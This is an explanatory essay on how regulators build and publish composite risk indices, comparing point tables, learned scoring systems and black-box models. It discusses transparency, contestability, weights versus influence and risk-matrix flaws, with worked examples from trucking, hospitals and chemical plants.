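# Composite Indices in Public Risk Regulation: Transparency, Contestability and Accountability

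## Composite indices and the argument for them

A composite index is a single score or class that an organisation computes from several measurements, called indicators, such as a count of violations or the concentration of a pollutant. Public agencies use these indices to warn people about dirty air, pick trucking firms for investigation, set payments to health insurers and rank farmers' bids for conservation money. In a handbook for the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2008) add that some model must determine how the indicators combine. In a regulator's index, that model is often just a table of points.

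Suppose a city scores restaurant kitchens on three indicators. A fridge at 5°C or below earns no points, one between 5°C and 8°C earns 2, and a warmer one earns 4. The values 5 and 8 are thresholds. Traces of pests earn 3 points, which the city doubles because it thinks pests matter more, so pests have a weight of 2. Overdue staff training earns 1 point. An inspector visits any kitchen with a total of 7 or more within the week, which makes 7 the cut-off. A kitchen with no pests and up-to-date training but a fridge at 12°C scores only 4, so it doesn't get a visit. Statisticians call this compensatory aggregation, because good results on pests and training have offset a fridge that is too warm to keep food safe.

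The numbers in such a scheme come from judgement. In the Joint Research Centre handbook, Nardo and colleagues concede that building a composite index depends more on the modeller's craft than on accepted scientific rules. They also describe a long dispute between "aggregators", who think a summary figure captures something real and attracts attention from the press and policy makers, and "non-aggregators", who would publish only a good set of indicators because they find the weights arbitrary.

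### Why regulators condense

A regulator can rarely stop at separate indicators. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, or FMCSA (2026), said it oversees more than 800,000 US truck and bus companies with nearly 9.3 million drivers. According to the trade magazine Land Line, federal and state staff carried out 11,671 compliance reviews among some 567,000 interstate carriers in fiscal year 2019. That is about one carrier in fifty, so somebody has to choose which ones to review. An inspector who chooses a firm by reading through files of violations is also weighing indicators, but nobody can see how. An index puts the weighting in writing and applies it to every firm.

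Agencies use composite indices in three main ways. The first is to alert the public. The US air quality index, for example, converts pollutant concentrations into a number and a colour, which a parent can use to decide whether a child with asthma should play outside.

In compliance work, a score affects how an agency treats a firm it already supervises. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) describes the percentiles, from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), that the agency uses to target warning letters, inspections and investigations. Medicare, the US health programme for older and disabled people, gives private plans star ratings. CTeL's *Medicare Advantage (MA) Star Ratings* explains that these ratings determine the plans' bonus payments as well as helping people compare plans.

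Governments also use scoring auctions, which rank bids by points for price and other qualities. One example is the US Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to take environmentally sensitive land out of production. According to the Farm Service Agency's *Conservation Reserve Program General Signup 66* (2026), staff rank the offers by an Environmental Benefits Index, and the Secretary of Agriculture sets the cut-off after sign-up closes.

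These uses differ in who has reason to object. A wrong air alert affects a whole city and singles out no one. A wrong percentile affects one firm, which knows about it and may have a lawyer. A farmer who loses an auction has a clear grievance, but the ranking compares each offer with all the others, so the farmer's own score only partly explains the result. Most of the handbook covers country rankings, where a government that slips three places in a league table of innovation may be embarrassed but does not face an inspection. Where a cut-off triggers an official act, people need to know how the score was calculated and whom to contact if it is wrong.

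### Black-box scores

A score is a black box when the people it affects cannot follow how it was calculated. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this happens when the function that produces the score is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or when its owner keeps it secret.

Complexity and secrecy are independent of each other. If the city in the example refused to publish its points, restaurants would face a simple but secret score. A complex model can also be public. In 2017 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended that FMCSA develop a model based on item response theory, a family of statistical methods best known for scoring exams. The agency built one and put the full modelling report in a public docket. It then rejected the model, partly because the industry and the public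 would struggle to replicate or interpret the results, according to FMCSA's *Revised Carrier Safety Measurement System* (2023). Anyone could download the report, but few could have used it to check a score. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, is both complex and secret. Rudin counts more than 130 factors in its computation, and the vendor does not disclose the formula.

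*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) adds readers' technical illiteracy as a source of opacity. A formula that an engineer understands at a glance may be incomprehensible to a truck driver or a judge.

Publishing a model ends secrecy but does not make a complex model easier to understand. An agency with a complex model must either replace it or supply a post-hoc explanation, an account of the score that a separate method produces afterwards. Rudin distrusts these explanations. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, so the original would be unnecessary. If an explanation matches the model only 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 percent of cases, and people who receive one cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

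Secrecy can also be partial. An agency may disclose an index's formula, its data, the individual scores or the reasons for its design, and each disclosure helps different people. FMCSA publishes its method, but because of a 2015 act of Congress it no longer shows the public its results for freight carriers, who must log in to see their own. A shipper looking for a safe haulier can therefore read how carriers are scored but cannot look up a carrier's score.

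### The argument for published rules

A rule-based index is a composite index whose thresholds, points and cut-offs are explicit rules that a person can apply, like the kitchen scheme. The case for it owes some of its force to episodes in which something less readable took its place. During the California wildfires of 2018 Google replaced the government's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial that Rudin co-wrote. Rudin's own list of harms from black boxes includes pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe. The argument has five premises:

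1. A person can read from a published rule-based index how a score arose.
2. Whoever can read that can challenge the score.
3. Challenges make officials answer for the index and for what they do with it.
4. Simplicity costs little accuracy.
5. Publication invites little gaming.

Governments should prefer published rule-based indices to black-box scores. Rudin supports the core of this view, urging people who make high-stakes decisions to build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. FMCSA took the same side when it concluded that the item response model would reduce transparency without improving safety. The democratic benefit of a published index depends on people being able to read it, challenge it and get an answer, and it is lost if any of these fails. A government might reasonably accept a modest loss of accuracy or some gaming in return for a large benefit.

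Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow, from the model itself, how the inputs produce the score. Rudin declines to give an all-purpose definition but often treats sparsity as a useful measure, because people can handle only about seven items at once. Published rules can be far from sparse. FMCSA's index draws on 959 different violations with severity weights from 1 to 10. In *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024), FMCSA announced a plan to merge them into 116 groups with weights of 1 or 2, and several trade associations agreed that this would be easier to understand. The agency's June 2026 methodology still describes the older categories. A carrier can work out its own raw measure with simple arithmetic, but its percentile rank also depends on other carriers' records.

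The literature on composite indices also uses "easy to interpret" in another sense. Nardo and colleagues use it to mean that the public finds one figure easier to take in than several separate indicators. The OECD repeats the point but warns that users often misread composite indices because they cannot see how the indices were produced. The argument requires people to know why today is red, which is a different skill from knowing that a red day is worse than a yellow one.

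Contestability is an affected party's practical ability to have a score reviewed and corrected if it thinks the score is wrong. It differs from recourse, which is the ability to get a better score by changing one's own conduct. FMCSA's complaint that carriers could not tell from the item response model how to improve their status was about recourse. A carrier with another firm's crash on its record needs contestability. Readable rules help it spot the mistake, and mistakes are common when a score has many inputs. Rudin estimates that if typing errors affect 1 percent of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys contain at least one. (With 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73 percent.) But for an error to be corrected, someone must have the duty to review the complaint and the power to change the record.

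People can also be given grounds for complaint without a published formula. US credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse an applicant, but not to explain exactly how each factor counted. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) traces this rule to two aims, helping consumers to correct errors or improve their credit and discouraging discrimination. It also reports that analysts doubt the notices give consumers much they can act on. Giving reasons alone may therefore achieve little, and it is not yet clear whether publishing a formula alone does better.

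Accountability is a relation in which an official must explain conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* includes a scheme by Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, whose elements are people who supply information, a forum that evaluates it, and changes that follow. Publication supplies the information. When FMCSA consulted on its new scheme, it received 176 comments. One anonymous commenter noticed that the proposed groups "Brakes" and "Brakes–OOS" (out of service) overlapped, and the agency merged them. This closely matches the argument that publishing the rules lets outsiders find faults and get them fixed. But the agency that wrote the rules also judged the objections, and it could have ignored this one with little consequence. Metcalf and colleagues see the same weakness in companies that act as author, forum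 and decision-maker for their own algorithms.

Rudin calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable. Where data are structured and the variables are meaningful, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, while the ability to interpret results let the team correct faults in the data. Rudin also reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. These are strong results, but they concern rules that a computer extracted from records of actual outcomes, whereas officials chose the points in the kitchen index. A table of points can look just like one of Rudin's rule lists even if nobody has checked it against outcomes, so evidence for the rule lists does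 not carry over to it.

Gaming means changing a measured indicator, or its reporting, to improve the score without reducing the underlying risk. A published formula makes this easier, but it also shows people how to earn points honestly, which agencies may want. The Farm Service Agency's *CRP General Signup 64* (2025) offers farmers 0, 5 or 20 points for steps that enhance wildlife habitat, and the 2026 notice invites them to ask staff how to maximise their points. A farmer who improves habitat to collect 20 points serves the programme's purpose, whereas a restaurant owner who moves the fridge thermometer to the coldest shelf games the index. The effect of publishing a formula therefore depends largely on how closely each indicator tracks the risk and how hard it is to fake.

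Some critics doubt that a readable index deserves trust. Andrea Saltelli helped to write the handbook's warnings that a composite index can disguise serious failings and can be used to support a policy somebody already wanted. Others doubt that readability is necessary. Cary Coglianese, an administrative lawyer, thinks that complex models can meet the legal standards that bind agencies. On that view, an official could answer for a model by showing a court what it is meant to achieve and how well it did in testing, even if no member of the public can follow it.

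## How a rule-based index and a black-box score are computed

Whether a person can follow a score depends on how it is calculated. For example, a hypothetical environmental agency builds a rule-based index to decide which chemical plants to inspect first.

### Building the index step by step

The agency first chooses its indicators: violations on record, years since the last audit and distance to the nearest homes. The OECD handbook recommends that builders start from what they want to measure, not from the available data. The agency wants to know how much harm a plant might do, which it cannot measure directly. It uses the time since the last audit as a proxy, because faults can build up unseen between audits. The handbook allows proxies when better data are missing, but recommends checking them as far as the data permit.

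Next, the agency needs a common scale, since it cannot add kilometres to years. The handbook lists nine ways to create one. The min-max method subtracts the lowest value in the data from each value and divides the result by the range, so that every indicator runs from 0 to 1. If plants are between 0 and 20 km from the nearest house, a plant at 0.9 km scores 0.045 and a plant at 1.1 km scores 0.055. If a new plant then opens 40 km from the nearest house, the range doubles and both scores halve, even though neither plant has moved.

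A rule-based index usually relies on categories instead. The agency sets thresholds for each indicator and attaches points to them:

| Indicator | Lowest points | Middle | Highest points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | none: 0 | one or two: 1 | three or more: 3 |
| Years since last audit | under 2: 0 | 2 to 5: 1 | over 5: 2 |
| Distance to homes | over 5 km: 0 | 1 to 5 km: 1 | under 1 km: 3 |

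Categories lose information, since a plant with thirty violations gets the same 3 points as a plant with three. But with fixed thresholds, a plant's points change only when its own figures change. Min-max scores, and points given for being in, say, the top 5 percent, can also change when other plants' figures change.

The agency then weights the points. It could set the weights by asking experts to divide 100 points among the indicators. According to the handbook, this method suits at most 10 to 12 indicators because a longer list overtaxes the experts. This index, like most composite indices, weights all indicators equally. Equal weighting is still a choice, and it can count the same misconduct twice, as it would if the agency added a fourth indicator for fines, which mostly follow from violations.

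Finally, the agency adds up the weighted points and compares the total with a cut-off:

S = Σ wⱼ pⱼ(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the plant's value on indicator j, pⱼ is the rule that turns this value into points, and wⱼ is the indicator's weight. All the weights are 1, and a total of 5 or more triggers an inspection.

Plant A has three violations, was last audited a year ago and is 0.9 km from the nearest homes. It scores 3 + 0 + 3 = 6, so the agency inspects it. Plant B has two violations, has not been audited for six years and is 1.1 km from the nearest homes. It scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the agency does not inspect it. A third violation would raise Plant B's score to 6, and the agency would then inspect it.

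Small changes near a threshold can decide the outcome. Plant A would score only 4 if it stood 200 metres further from the houses. A third violation would add 2 points to plant B's score, but a fourth would add nothing. The choice of weights can also affect the result. If the agency doubled the weight on audits, plant B would score 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 and get an inspection, although nothing at the plant had changed.

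### The maximum rule and the "if A and B" rule

A sum lets good results hide a bad one, as with the restaurant whose fridge stood at 12°C. An agency that wants to prevent this can take the highest weighted points instead of adding them up:

S = max wⱼ pⱼ(xⱼ)

No plant can now score more than 3, so the agency has to lower its cut-off, say to 3. Plant A reaches it and plant B, with 2, does not, unless B commits a third violation. For these plants the outcome is the same as under the sum, but the maximum rule is much stricter overall. Of the 27 possible combinations of points, nine add up to 5 or more, while 15 contain at least one 3. The six additional combinations include a plant that has no violations and a recent audit but stands 500 metres from a village. Plant A could avoid inspection under the sum by clearing one violation, but under the maximum rule its location would trigger an inspection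 even if it cleared all three. The audit date has no effect, since it never earns more than 2 points.

The other alternative uses no points. The agency might adopt a rule to inspect any plant that has three or more violations and is less than 1 km from homes. Plant A meets both conditions. Plant B is 100 metres too far away, so it could commit thirty violations without being inspected. If the agency widened the distance to 5 km, Plant B would be inspected after its third violation.

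| | Sum, cut-off 5 | Maximum, cut-off 3 | Three violations and homes under 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 6, inspect | 3, inspect | inspect |
| Plant B | 4, no visit | 2, no visit | no visit |
| Plant B after one more violation | 6, inspect | 3, inspect | no visit |

The OECD handbook also describes a compromise, geometric aggregation, which multiplies scores so that a very low one is harder to offset. According to the handbook, neither adding nor multiplying is suitable if the builder decides that, for example, economic growth cannot make up for environmental damage.

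### Points learned from past cases

So far officials have made up all the points. If the agency kept records of which plants later had accidents, a computer could derive the points from them. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, presented a method for this called SLIM. They developed it for medicine, but it would work in the same way for plants. The computer searches through possible tables of whole-number points, for example between −10 and 10, for the one with the lowest value of

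share of past cases classified wrongly + C₀ × number of indicators used

The constant C₀ is the most accuracy the method will give up to drop an indicator. If C₀ is 0.01, an indicator is kept only if it corrects at least one case in a hundred. A tiny additional penalty on large weights makes the method choose weights of 1 and 1 over 2 and 2 when both lead to the same decisions.

Users can add conditions of their own. Doctors at the sleep laboratory of Massachusetts General Hospital wanted to screen patients for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They asked for at most five rows and for false alarms in no more than 20 percent of patients without the disorder. They also ruled out any table in which a known risk factor, such as high blood pressure, lowered the score. From the records of 1,922 patients, with 33 yes-or-no indicators each, the computer produced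 this table:

| Indicator | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

A total above 1 predicts apnoea. In tests on patients whose records the computer had not used, tables built this way detected 61.4 percent of apnoea cases and gave false alarms for 20.9 percent of patients without apnoea, slightly above the doctors' limit for false alarms.

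SLIM gives only a yes or a no. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, adapted it so that each total corresponds to a probability. Their method, RiskSLIM, penalizes a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it was, instead of only counting mistakes. They used 5,427 recordings of brain activity from 41 hospitals to build a six-row table that estimates the chance that an intensive-care patient will have a seizure within a day. Five warning signs, such as earlier seizures, add 1 point each, and a sixth adds 2. For a total of S points, the risk is 1/(1 + e^(3−S)), which is 12 percent for a total of 1, 50 percent for 3 and 88 percent for 5. An agency with a table like this could choose its cut-off by deciding what chance of an accident justifies an inspection.

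A common shortcut is to fit an ordinary regression and round its coefficients to whole numbers. When Ustun and Rudin tried this on a bank's records of 41,188 telemarketing calls, rounding reduced every indicator to zero points, so all the clients got the same score.

Learning the points from data still requires human choices. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such methods need yes-or-no indicators, so somebody must first pick candidate thresholds, such as a body mass index of 30. The methods also need many past cases with known outcomes, so an agency that has seen only two accidents in ten years has almost no data to learn from.

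### Rules induced from classified cases

An agency may have experienced inspectors who can tell a worrying plant from a safe one but cannot agree on weights. Corrente, Greco and colleagues (2025) turn such judgements into if-then rules in *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules*. Their technique, the dominance-based rough set approach, is based on the principle that if one case does at least as well as another on every indicator, it should not be put in a worse class.

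Suppose the inspectors sort twenty familiar plants into "inspect" and "leave". The computer takes an "inspect" plant with, say, three violations and homes 0.9 km away, and finds every plant with at least as many violations and homes at least as near. If the inspectors marked all of these "inspect" too, the computer writes the rule that a plant with three or more violations and homes within 0.9 km needs an inspection. It repeats this for every plant and every combination of indicators, drops any rule that a more general one makes redundant, and keeps a small set of rules that covers all the examples. The thresholds come from the sorted plants, and the rules use no weights.

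Corrente and colleagues illustrate the method with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to assess consciousness after a brain injury. A doctor rates eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, and adds up the ratings. A total of 13 to 15 means a mild injury, 9 to 12 a moderate one, and 8 or less a severe one. Corrente and colleagues invented 21 patients, classified them by this scale and obtained 17 rules, seven of which are enough to cover all 21 patients.

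A new patient opens the eyes only in response to pain (2), talks confusedly (4) and can locate a source of pain (5). One of the seven rules classes a patient as moderate or better if speech and movement both rate at least 3. Another classes a patient as moderate or worse if eye opening rates at most 3 and speech at most 4. This patient meets both, so the class is moderate. The scale gives the same class with a total of 11, but the total doesn't show which symptoms led to it, as the rules do.

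However, the rules and the scale sometimes classify the same patient differently. A patient with ratings of 3, 4 and 6 has a total of 13, which is mild on the scale but moderate under the seven rules. None of the 21 invented patients had this combination. The scale has only 120 possible combinations, so Corrente and colleagues could have avoided the problem by classifying all of them.

They apply the method in four settings and regard the rules as readable by design in two of them: the Glasgow scale, and a case where an investor classifies nine shares and the computer derives rules for judging others. In the other two, the rules explain a score already computed another way. One is the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, and the other is a score for possible hotel sites from a more elaborate method. The Glasgow scale fits poorly in the first pair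 because it existed before the rules, which only approximate it. Only the investor's rules create a new index.

For the Human Development Index, Corrente and colleagues need 31 rules to explain the classes of 193 countries. Senegal, for example, is in the lowest class because its children can expect no more than 11.3835 years of schooling and its adults have had, on average, no more than 4.8783. Rules can also contradict each other. One hotel site had to score at least 75 by one rule and at most 41.67 by another. Corrente and colleagues added a procedure for selecting compatible rules.

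### How the models behind black-box scores work

The plant index measures only its three indicators. Statisticians who use a latent-variable model assume that an unobservable quality, such as how well a hospital is run, affects all the indicators. They estimate this quality from the way the indicators move together. The more closely an indicator rises and falls with the others, the larger its loading, or influence on the score.

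The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which administers Medicare, used to rate hospitals in this way. CMS's *Enhancements of the Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating* (2017) explains that the agency sorted 57 quality measures into seven groups, such as mortality and safety of care, estimated a latent variable as each group's score, and took a weighted average of the scores. Anyone could have calculated the weighted average by hand, but each group score required an integral that a computer could only approximate, and the measures' loadings could change every quarter with the results of hospitals nationwide. Each quarter, one to three measures had a negative loading, so in principle a hospital could lower its score by doing better on them. CMS found that these loadings were statistically indistinguishable from zero and had little effect, but conceded that they looked bad.

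CMS also had no fixed cut-offs for the stars. A clustering procedure divided the hospitals into five groups with similar scores, and each group received a star rating. When CMS tested a version that let the procedure run until the groups were stable, along with two smaller changes, the number of five-star hospitals rose from 83 to 390, though no hospital's results had changed. In 2020 CMS replaced the latent variables with simple averages, according to the American Hospital Association's *Understanding CMS' Changes to Hospital Overall Star Ratings* (2022).

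Item response theory applies the same idea to answers that are right or wrong, or to violations that are present or absent. The National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017) sets out the model that FMCSA later tried and rejected. In simplified form, the probability p that an inspector finds a given violation at a trucking company is

log(p/(1 − p)) = β − αθ

A company's hidden safety is θ, with 0 for an average company and higher values for safer ones. The number β reflects how common a violation is, and α reflects how well the violation separates safe companies from unsafe ones. If a violation has a β of −2 and an α of 1, inspectors will find it in 12 percent of checks on an average company, 27 percent of checks on a company with a θ of −1, and 5 percent of checks on a company with a θ of 1.

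Anyone with a calculator can compute these percentages from θ, but a company knows its violations and needs to find its θ. A computer looks for the values of θ that best fit the company's whole record, given an α and a β for each of 899 items that inspectors might check. It estimates the αs and βs from the records of all the companies together. The panel expected to repeat the estimation every month, so changes in other companies' records could change a company's score.

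The panel saw this as a gain in transparency, since the weights would come from data by a stated method and experts' opinions would count for less. FMCSA took the opposite view. Both have a point, because a statistician can examine the model more thoroughly than a committee's agreed list of weights, but a haulier can do less with it. The model also gives a margin of uncertainty, which is wide for a company with few inspections, whereas the plant index gives plant B a 4 with no indication of how reliable that score is.

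Boosted trees are opaque for a different reason. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions. For example, a tree might add 0.3 to the score if a plant has three or more violations and there are homes within 2 km. Boosting builds many such trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the final score is the sum of their contributions. Each tree is easy to follow, but with 500 trees of four questions each, a person would have to answer 2,000 questions to score one plant. Even then, no single number would give the effect of a third violation, because that effect depends on the answers to other questions in hundreds of trees.

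Boosting can produce short tables of points instead of black-box scores, as Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) showed in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*. For yes-or-no predictions, their tables had on average 60 percent fewer rules than those from AutoScore, an existing method, and were competitive in accuracy. *SHAPoint* (2025) starts from a complex model and converts the contributions of its indicators into points. An agency could use either method to find its points and then publish and apply only the table.

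### Explaining a score afterwards

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes LIME, a widely used method of post-hoc explanation. LIME generates many slightly altered versions of a case, has the black box score them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights are supposed to show which indicators mattered in that case.

The plant index can show how LIME goes wrong because its actual rules are known. Plant B has two violations. If LIME compared it with versions that had one and three, the points for one, two and three violations would be 1, 1 and 3, and the best-fitting straight line would estimate that each violation adds 1 point. In fact, going from one violation to two adds nothing, and going from two to three adds 2 points. If the comparison included only one and two violations, the estimate would be 0 points per violation, and if it included only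 two and three, the estimate would be 2. LIME is often criticized for this instability, which can give two nearly identical firms with the same score quite different explanations.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further, concluding that a person who disputes such an explanation is disputing only an approximation of the model and therefore cannot truly contest the decision. This is slightly overstated. If an explanation mentions five violations and the firm has had two, the firm has learned of an error in its record and can ask for a correction. But it cannot use the explanation to show that the model treats violations unreasonably, because the explanation itself might be wrong.

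A readable model makes that kind of criticism possible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a model of pneumonia deaths that added up a separate effect for each indicator, so its users could see that asthma appeared to lower the risk. Fewer patients with asthma had died because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A black box could have learned the same pattern and rated the next patient with asthma as low-risk without anyone noticing.

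People can also explain a readable model badly. The doctors in the sleep study summarised their table by saying they would predict apnoea in a man who was 60 or over, had high blood pressure or had a body mass index of at least 30. In a woman they would require a body mass index of at least 40 and one of the other two conditions. But a woman of 65 with high blood pressure scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, which is above the cut-off whatever her weight, and the summary leaves her out if her body mass index is under 40. Anyone who has the table can find this mistake with a few seconds of arithmetic, but a patient given only the summary could not.

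## Interpretability: what a reader can learn from a published index

The case for published rules rests on the premise that people can see from an index how a score arose. The owner of the kitchen with a fridge at 12°C can calculate the score by hand and see how much each indicator contributes, with 4 points from the fridge and none from pests or training. The owner can also predict the effect of a change. Cooling the fridge to 7°C would lower the total to 2, while traces of pests would raise it to 10 and bring an inspector within the week. But to understand why the upper threshold is 8°C and not 9°C, or why pests count double, the owner needs information that the table does not contain.

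A person can have some of these abilities without the others. If the city sent owners only a list of their points, they could see what each item contributed to their score but could not predict how a cooler fridge would change it. FMCSA insists that carriers be able to reproduce their own scores, which they can do without knowing whether the severity weights are sensible.

### Following a rule and seeing its justification

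Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two complaints about models that people often treat as one. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can practically inspect them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but cannot find a sensible explanation for why they hold. Their example of a nonintuitive rule comes from the lawyer Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast.

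Selbst and Barocas test for inscrutability by simulatability, which is whether a person can run the model in their head, either completely or for only some of the inputs. They call this a "remarkably flat and functional" idea of understanding but treat it as the minimum, because people cannot judge a model they cannot follow. Having few variables makes a model easier to simulate, as do linearity (equal steps in an input produce equal steps in the output), monotonicity (the output never reverses direction as an input rises) and continuity (small changes in an input never cause jumps).

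A table of points usually has few variables and is usually monotonic, but its thresholds make it neither linear nor continuous, so it is easy to apply but hard to extrapolate from. For example, an owner who cools the fridge from 12°C to 9°C and sees no change in the score might conclude that temperature hardly matters, when cooling it slightly further would cross a threshold and change the score a great deal.

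According to Selbst and Barocas, people judge a rule they can see mostly by intuition. They worry about machine-learned rules too strange for intuition to handle, but they also warn that intuition can lead people to endorse false findings because they match what people already believe. With an index that officials wrote by hand, this second risk seems greater. A rule about pests and warm fridges sounds right, so a reader may accept it without asking how anyone chose the numbers.

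Their remedy is to document the values and constraints the developers started from, how these shaped the model, and how its output enters the final decision. In their example of credit scoring, lenders that want to avoid defaults and lenders that want to maximise profit will train their models to predict different things. Even with the same model, one lender might reject everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50 percent, while a credit union might have a loan officer look at everyone between 40 and 60 percent. A borrower could not learn any of this from the formula.

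### Weights and importance

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) argue in *Ratings and rankings* that an indicator's weight usually does not show how much the indicator matters. Readers commonly assume that it does, as do the experts who set weights by dividing 100 points among indicators.

Suppose an agency adds up two independent indicators with equal weights. Among the firms it regulates, the first indicator has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 3. The variance of an indicator is the square of its standard deviation, so the total has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10, and the second indicator supplies 90 percent of it. Where two firms have clearly different totals, the second indicator will usually be the reason. For independent indicators in general, the share of the variance that indicator i supplies is

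Sᵢ = wᵢ²σᵢ² / Σ wₕ²σₕ²

where w is an indicator's weight, σ is its standard deviation, and the sum runs over all the indicators. To give the two indicators equal influence, the agency would have to weight them 3 to 1, and a firm reading those weights would think that the agency cared mostly about the first.

The same thing happens with points. Suppose that half the city's kitchens have a fridge above 8°C and the rest keep theirs below 5°C, that half have overdue training, and that one in a hundred has pests. If these faults occur independently, fridge temperature accounts for about 87 percent of the variance in scores and pests for about 8 percent, although pests carry the most points. Readers can't work this out from the table alone, because it depends on how common each fault is.

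Standardising the indicators, so that each has the same variance, solves only part of the problem. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work, all standardised. If publications are unrelated to the other two, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, publications explain 23 percent of the variance in the index, while teaching and administration explain 66 percent each. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because teaching and administration overlap. A researcher could fairly complain that the university values teaching almost three times as much as publications, even though the two have equal weights.

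They then compared weights with influence in six real indices. Their measure, the main effect, is the fraction of the index's variance that would disappear on average if one indicator were held fixed. These are their results for the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*:

| Indicator | Weight | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Academic review | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Recruiter review | 0.10 | 0.54 |
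| Teacher/student ratio | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Citations per faculty member | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| International staff | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| International students | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Recruiters' opinions explain more than two and a half times as much of the ranking as the teacher/student ratio does, even though the ratio has twice the weight.

The published weights are still useful because they correctly show how changes in a single university's indicators offset each other. For example, a gain of one point in the teacher/student ratio makes up for a loss of two points with recruiters. Main effects instead show what separates high scorers from low scorers. A firm that wants to improve its own score needs the weights, but a citizen or legislator who wants to know what the index rewards needs the main effects, which agencies rarely publish.

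An agency may also be unable to give its indicators the importance it announces. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would produce the stated importance of the indicators. In most of their cases, the correlations in the data meant that no set of non-negative weights could do so. Corrente and colleagues relay a related warning that an index with many indicators often depends on a much smaller subset of them.

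### What thresholds hide

Regulators and safety managers often combine two indicators in a risk matrix, a grid with the probability of a harm along one side and its severity along the other. Each cell has a class such as low, medium or high. Few indices are easier to read, since a reader only has to find the row and column.

Suppose a two-by-two matrix scores probability and loss from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5 on each. Hazards above both thresholds are rated high, those above one are medium, and those below both are low. A hazard with a probability of 0.51 and a loss of 0.51 is high, and its expected loss (probability times loss) is 0.26. A hazard with a probability of 0.49 and a loss of 1.0 is only medium, although its expected loss is 0.49, almost twice as large. A regulator who cares more about catastrophes than averages would object even more strongly, because the medium hazard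 can also cause the worst possible loss.

Differences at the bottom of the matrix can be larger. A hazard at 0.49 on both scales is rated low, with an expected loss of 0.24. A hazard with a probability of 0.51 and a loss of 0.01 is rated medium, even though its expected loss is 0.005, about one forty-seventh as large.

Some of these errors can be systematic, although they may look like rare cases near a threshold. More severe accidents are often less frequent. Suppose that probability and loss add up to 0.75 for every hazard an agency faces. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales is rated low and has an expected loss of 0.14. A hazard with a probability of 0.65 and a loss of 0.10 is rated medium and has an expected loss of 0.065. Under this pattern, every low hazard has a larger expected loss than every medium one, so an agency that dealt with the medium hazards first would do worse than one that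 chose at random.

A finer grid reduces the errors but cannot remove them. Hazards with the same expected loss lie on a curve, and the cells of a matrix are rectangles, so some cells will always contain hazards on both sides of the curve. An agency could publish the expected loss instead, but it would need a number for each probability and each loss, and often it has only an expert's opinion that something is "unlikely" or "serious".

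Weather services use risk matrices to decide on public warnings. Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, describe in *Warnings based on risk matrices* a case in which the more threatening forecast gets the lower warning. In their example of heavy-rain warnings for Sydney, any probability below 10 percent counts as "unlikely" and never triggers a warning. Suppose the columns of the matrix treat moderate, severe and extreme rain as mutually exclusive categories. Forecast A gives each category a probability of 9 percent, so it produces no warning. Forecast B gives moderate rain 11 percent and the other two zero, and it produces a yellow warning. Yet Forecast A implies a 27 percent chance of at least moderate rain, compared with 11 percent for Forecast B.

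Taggart and Wilke fix this by nesting the categories, so that the columns mean "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". Forecast A then has probabilities of 27, 18 and 9 percent, and the 27 percent is enough for at least a yellow warning. The forecaster fills in every column and issues the highest resulting warning level, so the level can never fall because a hazard has become more likely or more severe. The method also requires precise definitions. If the categories are vague, two forecasters who agree on every probability can still issue different warnings, and a member of the public who can read the matrix may still not know what a yellow warning means.

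### California's environmental index

California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment builds CalEnviroScreen, an index that ranks the state's census tracts (small neighbourhood units) by pollution and by how vulnerable their residents are. The California Environmental Protection Agency uses it to designate the top 25 percent of tracts as disadvantaged communities. The state earmarks for these communities a quarter of the money that polluting companies pay into its cap-and-trade programme. They have received at least $7.2 billion since 2015, according to CalMatters (2026).

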